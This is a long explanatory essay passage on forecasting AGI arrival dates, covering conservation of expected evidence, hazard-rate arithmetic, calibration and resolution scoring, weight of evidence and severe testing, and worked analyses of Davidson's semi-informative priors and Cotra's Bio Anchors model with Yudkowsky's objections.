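A ten-sided die shows the same pattern without any exponentials. If someone rolls it once a day, the chance of at least one zero in ten days starts at 65%. It falls to 41% after five days without a zero, and to 10% after nine. Anyone watching only a run without a zero would see the forecast fall every day, as Alexander did.

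### The mean date and the median date

With a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the median wait for AGI is $\ln 2 / 0.1 \approx 6.9$ years, and it is still 6.9 years after five years without AGI. So a forecaster who says in 2027, 2032 and 2037 that AGI is about seven years away may have been consistent throughout, even though her median date has moved from late 2033 to late 2038 and then to late 2043.

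The theorem doesn't bind her median date, but it does bind her mean date, as we can see by calculating both for a forecaster who starts at the beginning of 2027. Her mean wait is $1/0.1 = 10$ years. Five years later there are two possibilities. With a 39% chance AGI has arrived, on average 2.3 years after the start. With a 61% chance it hasn't, and she expects to wait another ten years, which makes fifteen in all. Her expected future mean is

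$$0.393 \times 2.29 + 0.607 \times 15 \approx 10.0 \text{ years}$$

so the mean date obeys the rule. For the median we replace 15 with $5 + 6.93 = 11.93$. If AGI has already arrived, its date is known, so the median is simply that date:

$$0.393 \times 2.29 + 0.607 \times 11.93 \approx 8.1 \text{ years}$$

Her median is now 6.9 years from today, and she expects it to be 8.1 years from today when she next looks. She can't correct this by changing her median to 8.1 now, because there is a 56% chance that AGI will arrive within 8.1 years, and that chance would have to be 50% for 8.1 to be the median.

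Even the mean date drifts in the sense that worried Yudkowsky. It has a 61% chance of moving later by five years, balanced by a smaller chance of moving much further in the other direction. Lewis points out that many quantities behave like this. The expected value of a new start-up, for instance, usually slides towards zero but occasionally shoots up.

*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that the mean date is undefined for anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive, since no number can stand for "never" in the average. Averaging only over the cases where AGI does arrive avoids this problem, but the resulting conditional mean no longer obeys the rule. If the forecaster above adds a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, her conditional mean is still ten years today, but she expects that in five years it will be about eleven. This is because each year without AGI makes "never"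 more likely, and the conditional mean leaves that out.

### When the hazard is unknown or rising

Nobody knows the hazard rate of AGI, but forecasters learn about it by waiting. Tom Davidson's report on AI timelines (explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors*) treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. Each year without AGI is evidence that the chance is low, so the expected wait grows.

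Other forecasters think the hazard rises over time because computing power and investment are growing. The wait they expect then gets shorter even if AGI doesn't arrive. The table compares three hypothetical forecasters who begin with nearly the same median. One is certain of a 10% hazard, another gives equal chances to 5% and 20%, and the third thinks the hazard starts at zero and rises by three percentage points a year.

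| Years passed without AGI | Median wait, constant 10% | Median wait, 5% or 20% | Median wait, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 years | 6.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 5 | 6.9 years | 8.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 10.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 20 | 6.9 years | 13.0 years | 1.1 years |

All three obey the theorem, so a growing, shrinking or constant wait isn't enough to show that a forecaster has made a mistake. We also need to know what she believed about the hazard beforehand.

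The median *date* moves later in every column, even where the remaining wait shrinks. For the forecaster with the rising hazard, it moves from 6.8 to 8.4 years after the start once five years have passed without AGI. The same holds in general, because ruling out early dates can only make the median later. So if someone's median date moves earlier while AGI has still not arrived, she must have learned something besides its absence or changed her reasoning.

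### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, AGI is always twenty years away. This would be true if the hazard were constant at about 3.5% a year, since the median wait would stay at twenty years for as long as AGI failed to arrive. But that rate becomes harder to defend as the years pass. It gives only about a 9% chance of getting from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched the field, to 2026 without AGI, while a hazard of 1% a year gives about 50%. Seventy years without AGI should have multiplied the odds of the 1% rate relative to the 3.5% rate by more than five. To keep saying "twenty years" throughout, a forecaster would have needed either complete certainty about the hazard or enough good news about AI to offset the lengthening wait.

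It is less clear that people did keep saying AGI was about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, took 95 timeline predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single date. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AGI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). One explanation they discuss is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove the predictor wrong during their career. They also tested the theory that people predict AGI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They rejected this theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

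These figures support the joke only modestly, since roughly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the range. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years.

The comparison of experts and non-experts was also a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, so several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by profession. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. The figure for the whole set was 36%. The cluster remained after the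 correction, but it is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI, and they may have chosen that work because they already thought AGI was near.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions had much the same spread as the rest, and suggested that recent forecasters might be repeating old errors. But a prediction could count as failed only if its date had passed by 2012, which excludes a 1970 prediction that AI was a century away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that comparing failed predictions with all predictions differs from comparing old predictions with new ones. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reports that old and new predictions do look fairly similar, apart from the very earliest, and treats this as weak evidence that forecasters respond little to events.

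Surveys are better evidence than collected public statements, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to announce it. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues. Their forecasts were more pessimistic than the best-known early statements and not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys, although the survey offered no answer between twenty and fifty years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers have not simply said "twenty years" every year since Dartmouth. Experts also made a large revision in response to failure. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, few of them even discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the field's earlier overoptimism.

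The predicted wait has shortened more recently. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says that a forecast centred on the 2050s, like Cotra's in 2020, no longer seems plausible, and that most current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The wait in the joke now matches only the later dates in that range.

### What real sluggishness would look like

A sluggish forecaster moves in the right direction but not far enough. She may say 80% when her evidence already supports 95%. Over many questions this makes her underconfident, since events she gives 80% happen more than 80% of the time. Lewis proposes checking for underconfidence directly, and also comparing each forecaster's first predictions with later ones. If the first are well calibrated and the later ones become steadily more underconfident, the forecaster is failing to absorb new evidence. He guesses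 that weaker forecasters more often overreact to recent news.

Both checks need a lot of data. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty events an 80% chance, nineteen or more of them will happen about 7% of the time by luck. A forecaster with that record may therefore look sluggish without being so.

Having been ahead of the crowd is a poor substitute for this kind of record. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus correctly gives a 90% chance, while an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on each of those the consensus drifts up towards the overconfident forecaster, who seems to have been ahead. But the tenth event doesn't happen, and the overconfident forecaster's larger error on it outweighs the smaller errors on the other nine. The consensus ends up with a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where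 lower is better) of 0.090, and the overconfident forecaster with 0.098. Yudkowsky may have been right about Metaculus, but others moving towards his position doesn't establish that he was.

Metaculus examined its community forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Its staff then simulated the scores that perfectly calibrated forecasts would get, and nearly a quarter were worse than 0.207. With so few questions, they could not reject perfect calibration, but they did not claim to have shown it. A separate check of about 1,000 Metaculus questions on all subjects found hardly any tendency for forecasts to keep moving in the same direction from one day to the next.

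Milestones short of AGI provide more forecasts to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates surveyed AI experts gave for particular tasks with what happened. The experts correctly expected AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023, but good answers to questions with no definite correct answer, which they expected in 2026, came in 2022. One early arrival proves little, but if most milestones on a long list came early, and the experts repeated the error in later surveys, that would be evidence that they update too slowly, which no single drifting forecast can provide.

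## What does it mean for a model to carry no information?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to AGI by 2030 and decides that no benchmark result, product launch or failed project next year will change that figure. She satisfies conservation of expected evidence, because her forecast will be 50% after each of these events and so will average 50%. She has to lower it only as years pass in which AGI could have come but didn't. She can do this, ignore everything else that happens in AI, and still satisfy the theorem.

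This is possible because the theorem fixes the average of her future forecasts but not their spread. Boris held that nothing short of AGI bears on his 50% chance of AGI by 2040, so his future forecasts have no spread. To say what might be wrong with his model, we need a criterion about spread.

Take a list of things that could happen before the deadline. If each of them, and each combination of them, has a likelihood ratio of one, then on that model they are statistically independent of whether AGI arrives in time. Someone who believed the model could watch all of them and learn nothing about the date. In that sense the model carries no information, and the charge always concerns a particular list of observations. (Combinations matter because two results can be uninformative separately but informative together.)

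### Measuring the information in a milestone

Most models fall somewhere between complete indifference and certainty, so a measure is more useful than a yes-or-no test. The standard one is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for an event of probability $p$ is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

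Entropy is one bit when $p$ is 50% and zero when $p$ is 0% or 100%. The mutual information between a hypothesis $H$ and a milestone $E$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after looking:

$$I(H;E) = h(P(H)) - \big[P(E)\,h(P(H\mid E)) + P(\neg E)\,h(P(H\mid \neg E))\big]$$

The moderately hard milestone from earlier was 80% likely if AGI is coming by 2030 and 40% likely if it isn't. The forecaster started at 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. Success raised her probability to 67%, where the entropy is 0.918 bits, and failure lowered it to 25%, where the entropy is 0.811 bits. Success had a 60% chance and failure a 40% chance, so her expected entropy after the result was 0.875 bits. The milestone therefore provides about 0.125 bits of information on average.

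If she thought the milestone had a 60% chance either way, she would stay at 50% after success or failure, and the result would give her no information. The almost certain milestone (95% and 85%) and the long shot (15% and 5%) each provide about 0.021 bits, a sixth as much as the moderately hard one. Each could cause one large revision, but she thinks that revision is unlikely.

All these figures depend on the forecaster's own likelihoods, so a model that passes the no-information test may still be bad. An astrologer who thought that the position of Saturn strongly indicated the date of AGI would find high mutual information between the two. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the related point in *Predictive Distributions in Statistics* (2026) that a Bayesian agent is always convinced its updating will converge on the truth, but it can be wrong.

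### Forecasts that are right to stay still

A good model can also fail the test. Astronomers forecast eclipses decades ahead, and almost nothing that happens in the meantime changes the forecast. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the event itself, and an event with a probability of 99.9999% has an entropy of only about 0.00002 bits, so later observations can add very little. The forecast already reflects evidence, since different measurements of the Moon's orbit would have given a different date. It can also be clearly refuted, because astronomers would lose their confidence in it if the eclipse failed to appear. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance cannot use this defence, because the entropy of her forecast is one full bit, which leaves much more to learn.

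Boris could defend himself better by comparing his case to a fair coin. If we know that a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% whatever the earlier tosses showed, and anyone who revised it after a run of tails would forecast worse. The likelihood ratios are one because there is nothing to find out. But the earlier tosses are evidence about whether the coin is fair. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as probable with a two-headed coin, so someone who began by giving that possibility one chance in a thousand should now give it about 50%. Like the claim that the coin is fair, Boris's claim that milestones are unrelated to the date of AGI is a claim about the world, and we can ask him for reasons to believe it.

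A fixed base rate is harder to judge because it can look like good forecasting. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. Bröcker (2008) observes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the long-run frequency is always a reliable forecast, though many people would agree it isn't very informative.

### Calibration and resolution

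The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these two qualities in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). He split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose a forecaster makes $N$ forecasts and says $P_k$ on $n_k$ of those occasions. Write $\bar o_k$ for the fraction of those occasions on which the event happened, and $\bar o$ for the fraction over all occasions. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k - P_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

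The first sum measures calibration error and is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second sum is resolution, which measures how well her forecasts separate the occasions when the event is likely from those when it isn't. Higher resolution improves the score by lowering it. The last term depends only on how often the event happens.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100: 24 of the 40 days with low air pressure and 6 of the other 60. The table compares four forecasters.

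| Forecaster | Low-pressure days | Other days | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Informed | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Overconfident | 80% | 0% | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.172 |
| Reversed | 10% | 60% | 0.250 | 0.060 | 0.400 |

The constant forecaster has no resolution because she gives the same number every day, so the frequency of rain on the days she gives it is the overall frequency. The overconfident forecaster is badly calibrated but still scores better than the constant forecaster. The reversed forecaster scores worst, yet anyone who noticed her mistake could swap her numbers and get the informed forecast. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot add resolution.

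Bröcker extended the decomposition to all proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. With a logarithmic score, the resolution term is the mutual information between forecast and outcome. It is about 0.21 bits for the informed forecaster and zero for the constant forecaster.

Nobody can measure the resolution of an AGI forecast this way, because there will be only one outcome to score. A forecaster can still use her own probabilities to calculate how much she expects an observation to improve her score. Watching the moderately hard milestone would lower her expected Brier score on AGI by 2030 from 0.25 to about 0.21. If she thought the milestone was equally likely whether or not AGI arrived by 2030, watching it would leave her expected score at 0.25.

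Siegert warns in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the plain base rate is often a poor benchmark for forecasts when the data have a trend. He examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score that extends the Brier score to continuous quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when compared with the long-run spread of temperatures, but only 0.043 when compared with a simple extrapolation from the previous summer, so nearly half of their apparent information was available to anyone who knew the previous summer's temperature.

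The equivalent benchmark for a timeline model is a forecast that changes only because time passes. For example, a forecast based on a constant hazard rate gives a lower probability of AGI by 2030 after each year without AGI. A model whose probability also falls each year should be credited with information about AI only if its revisions differ from those of the constant-rate forecast.

### Which observations, and by when?

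The eclipse and the coin show that asking whether a forecast moved is too crude a test. It is better to ask which observations should have moved it, by what date, and whether they did. To answer that, a modeller has to name some observations, estimate how likely each is if AGI will arrive by the deadline and if it won't, and compare her later revisions with the ones those probabilities imply. If she gave the milestone probabilities of 80% and 40% and kept her forecast at 50% after it was missed, she has either ignored her model or changed it, and she should say which.

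Yudkowsky's essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* explains why the observations have to come first. In its example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound, but they disagree only about the word "sound", since neither expects a recorder left in the forest to pick up anything different. Yudkowsky advises asking which experiences a belief predicts and, better still, which it rules out. Alchemists could connect phlogiston, a supposed cause of fire, to any fire they had already seen, but they could not use it to make predictions.

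The date matters because two forecasters can have a real disagreement that nothing will settle for years. One may have a median AGI arrival date of 2032 and the other 2045, while both expect the same benchmark scores and products next year. Next year's evidence won't help us choose between their forecasts, but they may expect very different things in 2031. If they expect the same things until AGI arrives, only the arrival date can provide evidence for one model over the other.

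Yudkowsky's question needs adjusting for probabilistic forecasts, since a forecast of 30% or 70% rules nothing out. We can ask which observations a model assigns a lower probability than rival models do, and how much lower. The answer is a matter of degree, which avoids the problem Popper's criterion had with probabilistic claims.

### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence* he describes the unit Turing invented for it, the ban, named after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' stationery was printed. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 4. Good thought a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that people could perceive.

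Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a forecaster can add weights to the logarithm of her prior odds. For the moderately hard milestone, success has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a weight of +3.0 decibans, while failure has a ratio of 1/3 and a weight of −4.8. If AGI is coming by 2030, success has an 80% chance, so the expected weight is $0.8 \times 3.0 - 0.2 \times 4.8 \approx 1.5$ decibans in favour. If it isn't coming by then, the expected weight is about 1.7 decibans against.

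Turing pointed out to Good in 1941 that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative, and that it is zero only when every possible observation has zero weight, meaning a likelihood ratio of one. So if even one possible observation has a different likelihood ratio, the model carries information, and a forecaster who accepts it should expect new observations to move her towards the truth.

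She should expect this only on average, though. Suppose she watches ten such milestones, which are independent of each other once we fix whether AGI is coming by 2030. If it is, their total weight will average 14.5 decibans, enough to take her from 50% to about 97%. But there is still a 12% chance that six or fewer will succeed, in which case the total will count against AGI by 2030. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) gives a general version of this result for weights that follow a bell curve, and calls it "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". When the expected weight is 16 decibans, a likelihood ratio of about 40, there is a one-in-six chance that the actual ratio will be below 2.5.

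Real milestones are also less independent than these. If five benchmark scores rise because one company trained a larger model, adding five full weights counts much of the same evidence five times. Good's rule is to weigh each item given all the items already used, so an exact repetition has zero weight.

### Possible answers and informative ones

Scott Garrabrant's essay *Yes Requires the Possibility of No* applies the same idea to everyday questions. One of its characters, George, has 80% confidence in a belief that benefits him socially. He thinks that looking for evidence would probably raise his confidence to 90% but might lower it to 10%, and he decides not to look because of that possible fall. By conservation of expected evidence, his confidence after looking must average 80%, so the rise has a 7/8 chance and the fall a 1/8 chance. The search would provide about 0.25 bits of information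 on average, twice as much as the moderately hard milestone, and the fall George wants to avoid is the more informative outcome. A forecaster known for a particular AGI date has a similar reason not to say which results would change that date.

*Yes, and Requires the Possibility of No, Because* expresses Garrabrant's principle in terms of entropy. If we already know that the answer to a question will be "yes", the answer has zero entropy and we learn nothing from hearing it.

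A prediction can turn out wrong without testing an AGI forecast. A milestone with a 60% chance of being reached whether or not AGI is coming has an entropy of 0.97 bits, because its outcome is very uncertain, but it carries no information about when AGI will arrive. A modeller can therefore publish bold predictions about next year's AI products and get half of them wrong without any of the results counting against her AGI forecast. The predictions test the forecast only if she has said how each result would change it.

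### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar demand in *Severe Testing* (2025) without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. She holds that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. Suppose a modeller predicts that METR's time horizon will be longer next year than it is now. If it is, the model agrees with the data, but nearly every rival model would too, so the test was not severe. Predicting that the horizon will double in four to five months would test the model more severely.

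*Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) cites a weaker form of Mayo's principle, which says that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding a flaw even if one existed. A Bayesian would agree with Mayo here, because if a model would almost certainly pass a test whether it is true or false, the likelihood ratio from passing is close to one.

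Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, try to express severity in Bayesian terms. They measure a test by the weight of evidence it can be expected to produce in either direction, which is 3.7 decibans for the moderately hard milestone and zero for an uninformative one. Specific hypotheses do well by this measure. In an imaginary trial of two treatments, one hypothesis says only that treatment A succeeds with fewer than half of patients and treatment B with more than half. Another says 20–30% for A and 70–80% for B. When the results fit both, four patients per treatment give the specific hypothesis a likelihood ratio of 4.4 against a model that allows any success rates, while twenty per treatment give the vague one only 3.9. But the specific hypothesis's ratio falls quickly towards zero as the results move outside its range.

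Mayo objects that such comparisons can make a hypothesis look well supported just because its rival is weak. Observing a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite ratio, but it hardly tests the 90% figure. Similarly, a large jump in AI capabilities could be strong evidence for AGI by 2030 over the view that progress has stopped, but almost no evidence for it over AGI in 2040. She wants the test to cover every way the hypothesis could be false.

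It is difficult to calculate how probable a milestone would be if a timeline hypothesis were false. If "AGI by 2030" is false, AGI could arrive in 2031, in 2090 or never, and a milestone in 2027 has a different probability in each case. The forecaster's figure of 40% might be an average of 60% if AGI comes in the early 2030s and 30% otherwise, with the second case twice as likely. A Bayesian gets those weights from her prior, but Mayo does not use priors. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) argues that her account lacks a general way to construct the probability of data when a hypothesis is false, and considers this a serious difficulty. Timeline models also often have many parameters, and the statistician Christian Robert doubts that severity extends to complex models. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019),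 he complains that her book deals almost entirely with models of one or two parameters.

The deepest disagreement is about data that someone has searched for a hypothesis that fits. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, under which the evidence in a result depends only on how probable each competing hypothesis made it, so it doesn't matter whether the modeller chose her hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Van Dongen and colleagues agree that the severity of a test doesn't change a Bayesian's assessment of a finished experiment, and they treat severity as a property of the experiment's design. Mayo argues that a method that would probably have found a success somewhere has not tested anything, however well the chosen hypothesis fits.

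Suppose a modeller tries twenty trends, each with a 5% chance of predicting next year's benchmark score by luck. Even if all twenty are worthless, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed, so Mayo would give the success little credit. A Bayesian who looks only at the successful trend, and assumes that a genuine trend would be sure to succeed, gets a likelihood ratio of 20 in its favour. But if she knows about all twenty, and thinks that at most one is genuine and that each is equally likely to be genuine, she has to spread her prior over them. If exactly one trend succeeds, her likelihood ratio for "one of these trends is genuine" against "none is genuine" is 1.

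Mayo rejects this way of reaching the answer because she thinks the fault lies in the test rather than in how believable the trend was beforehand. But both she and the Bayesian need to know how many other trends the modeller tried to judge the successful one correctly.

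## How do two well-known models respond to failures and achievements?

Around 2020, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) produced two timeline models that respond to different kinds of evidence. The forecast from Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors changes when a year passes without AGI, but does not depend on what AI systems can do. The forecast from Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors depends on the price of computing power, how much developers spend on it and how efficient their methods are. Davidson and Cotra both described their models in enough detail for us to work out how a failure or an achievement changes the forecast.

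### Updating on failure alone

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956. Each year, this person receives a note stating how much effort is going into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what the person should believe. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

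He starts from the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Applied to AI with one trial a year from 1956, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it implies that researchers in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. If we count each month as a trial instead, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed.

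Davidson keeps the rule's structure and makes four of its inputs adjustable:

- The *trial* is the unit of effort that might produce AGI, such as a calendar year.
- The *start date* is when trials begin to count, usually 1956.
- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds, judged before anyone has tried.
- The *number of virtual successes* sets how strongly the first estimate resists evidence. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the yearly chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

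For yearly trials he prefers one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300. This is like having already watched 300 trials, of which one succeeded. After $n$ real failures the record is one success in $300 + n$ trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{300+n}$$

By 2020 there had been 64 failures, which makes the chance for the following year 1/364. To reach 2036 without AGI, all of the next sixteen years have to fail. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it:

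$$\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{363}{379}\approx 95.8\%$$

The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 16/379, or 4.2%.

The 1/300 is a judgement. Davidson lists eleven ambitious achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed, he assumes more cautiously that a serious field has a 25% chance of reaching such a goal in its first century, which corresponds to 1/300. Famous mathematical conjectures, which he considers a less relevant comparison, give about 1/170. He thinks anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 is reasonable, which gives a probability of between 1.5% and 8.9% for AGI by 2036.

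He also defines a trial in other ways. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, the central estimate for 2036 is 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, the estimate is 15%, because he expected computing power to grow quickly, which would fit many trials into the period. He combines the three versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, to get his central figure of 8%. This falls to 1% with less favourable inputs and rises to 18% with more favourable ones. According to Epoch AI, the combined forecast does not reach 50% until after 2100.

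### What one more failure does

In the yearly version, a failure in 2021 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 16/379 (4.2%) to 15/379 (4.0%). Nearly all of that fall comes from having one year fewer before the deadline. If we extend the deadline to 2037 to keep the window at sixteen years, the probability falls only from 4.22% to 4.21%. Even the whole record of failure since 1956 lowers the sixteen-year forecast only modestly, from 5.1% to 4.2%.

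These tiny revisions are what conservation of expected evidence requires. At the end of 2020 there is one chance in 364 that the forecast will jump to 100% within a year, and 363 chances in 364 that it will slip to 15/379. The average is

$$\frac{1}{364}\times 1+\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{15}{379}=\frac{16}{379}$$

A forecaster who thought success this year was very unlikely learns little when it doesn't happen. Davidson uses this point to answer sceptics who say that AGI must be far off because people have been trying for so long. In his model, the record of failure alone cannot push the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone whose forecast is well below that must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

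The same arithmetic gives a forecast of 10/379, or 2.6%, at the end of 2026, after six more failures. In those six years AI went from GPT-3, a language model that wrote passable paragraphs, to systems that complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. The model would give the same forecast if nobody had improved on GPT-3. By the standard of the last section, its forecast carries no information about AI's achievements. The yearly version of the model hardly differs from a forecast with a constant hazard rate.

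The version based on computing power does respond to investment. Plans for larger training runs raise the forecast because they mean more trials, but once the runs have happened without producing AGI, they count as evidence against it. If developers triple the computing power of their largest system in a year, the forecaster counts about 110 increases of 1% and, unless AGI arrives, records each as a failure. The count is the same whether the new system is a disappointment or the most capable machine ever built.

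### Why Davidson left the achievements out

Davidson excludes this evidence on purpose, because people disagree about how much of the way to AGI has been covered and he wants a forecast that doesn't depend on the answer. He offers it as a starting point that others can update with what they know. Suppose someone starts with his yearly figure of 4.2%, or odds of 16 to 363, and thinks recent progress is five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Their odds become 80 to 363, a probability of 18%. They have to justify the likelihood ratio, and anyone who disagrees with it can replace it without changing the rest of the calculation.

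He also acknowledges the model's limitations. It excludes evidence that some people will consider the most important. Its near-term probabilities are too high, since it was obvious in 2021 that AI systems were not about to become AGI. Its inputs come from comparisons so vague that a slightly harder definition of AGI would probably not change them. The assumption of a constant chance of success per trial is also unrealistic. But when he tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, its yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of the original model's after a few decades.

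For the near-term problem he suggests a simple fix. Someone who is confident that AGI won't arrive before 2026 can count the years up to then as failures in advance, which lowers his central figure for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. This lets a forecaster use evidence about AI's abilities, but only when it is discouraging. If weak systems in 2021 would lower her forecast by 3.4 percentage points, then to be consistent, strong ones would have had to raise it, and she needs her own likelihood ratio to calculate by how much.

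Whether Davidson's model is unfalsifiable depends on how people use it. As a final forecast, it has the same defect as Boris's forecast, because Boris held that nothing short of AGI bears on his date. It is much easier to defend as a prior, and we could test the method on other technologies. Davidson proposes collecting the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking whether his approach would have given well-calibrated forecasts for them.

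### A model driven by computing power

Cotra tries to use the evidence about AI that Davidson set aside. Her report forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives the report's results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The calculation begins with the amount of computation needed to train such a system. Nobody knows this amount, so Cotra estimated it using several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. She based some on the computing power of the human brain, estimating how much training a network of similar size would need. That estimate depends on whether the system has to plan seconds or years ahead. The largest anchor is all the computation that animal nervous systems performed during evolution, about $10^{45}$ operations, most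 of it by nematode worms. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution.

She then projected how much computation developers could use, based on the price of computing power, their willingness to pay for it and the progress of algorithms. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so she multiplied the three trends to get what forecasters call effective compute. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of the requirement distribution that effective compute has passed by then.

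A stripped-down version shows how the date comes out. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about $10^{23}$ operations. Suppose transformative AI needs $10^{35}$, a million million times as many, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Then the wait is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}\approx 21.6\text{ years}$$

which gives about 2042. Cotra's own median was ten years later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it took up a noticeable share of the economy.

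Failures and achievements affect this model indirectly. Cheaper chips or larger budgets bring the forecast date forward, and a slump in investment pushes it back. An AI system that passes a difficult exam does not change the date unless it leads someone to spend more.

### Yudkowsky's and nostalgebraist's objections

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to the whole method. Much of his essay is an imaginary debate with earlier forecasters, starting with Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at $10^{13}$ operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it around 2010. They did so in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Yudkowsky says that the date of AGI depends on the available hardware, what researchers know, and how much hardware they need given that knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available hardware but almost no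 information about the other two.

He also argues that an estimate based on the most efficient method known today will probably turn out too high, because researchers look for methods that need less computation and knowledge is seldom lost. Under conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster who expects to lower her estimate, on average, should lower it now. Cotra had included algorithmic progress for this reason, but Yudkowsky thought her rate absurdly slow. Her model had the necessary computation halving every two to three years, so researchers in 2021 would have been only about fifty times as efficient as those of 2006. Someone using the methods of 2006 could then have matched any AI system of 2021 with fifty times its computing power, yet in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks with more than a few layers.

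A 2020 report forecast AGI in about 2050, which fits Platt's law, a joking generalisation by the writer Charles Platt that AI forecasts always put AGI thirty years away. Yudkowsky suggested that the "tunable underdetermined parameters" in the report's model had let it produce a date that people find comfortable.

Astral Codex Ten recounts a narrower criticism from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who thought the model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing power, would continue. If it continues for long enough, developers can eventually afford even the amount of computing power in the evolutionary anchor. He also mentioned that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

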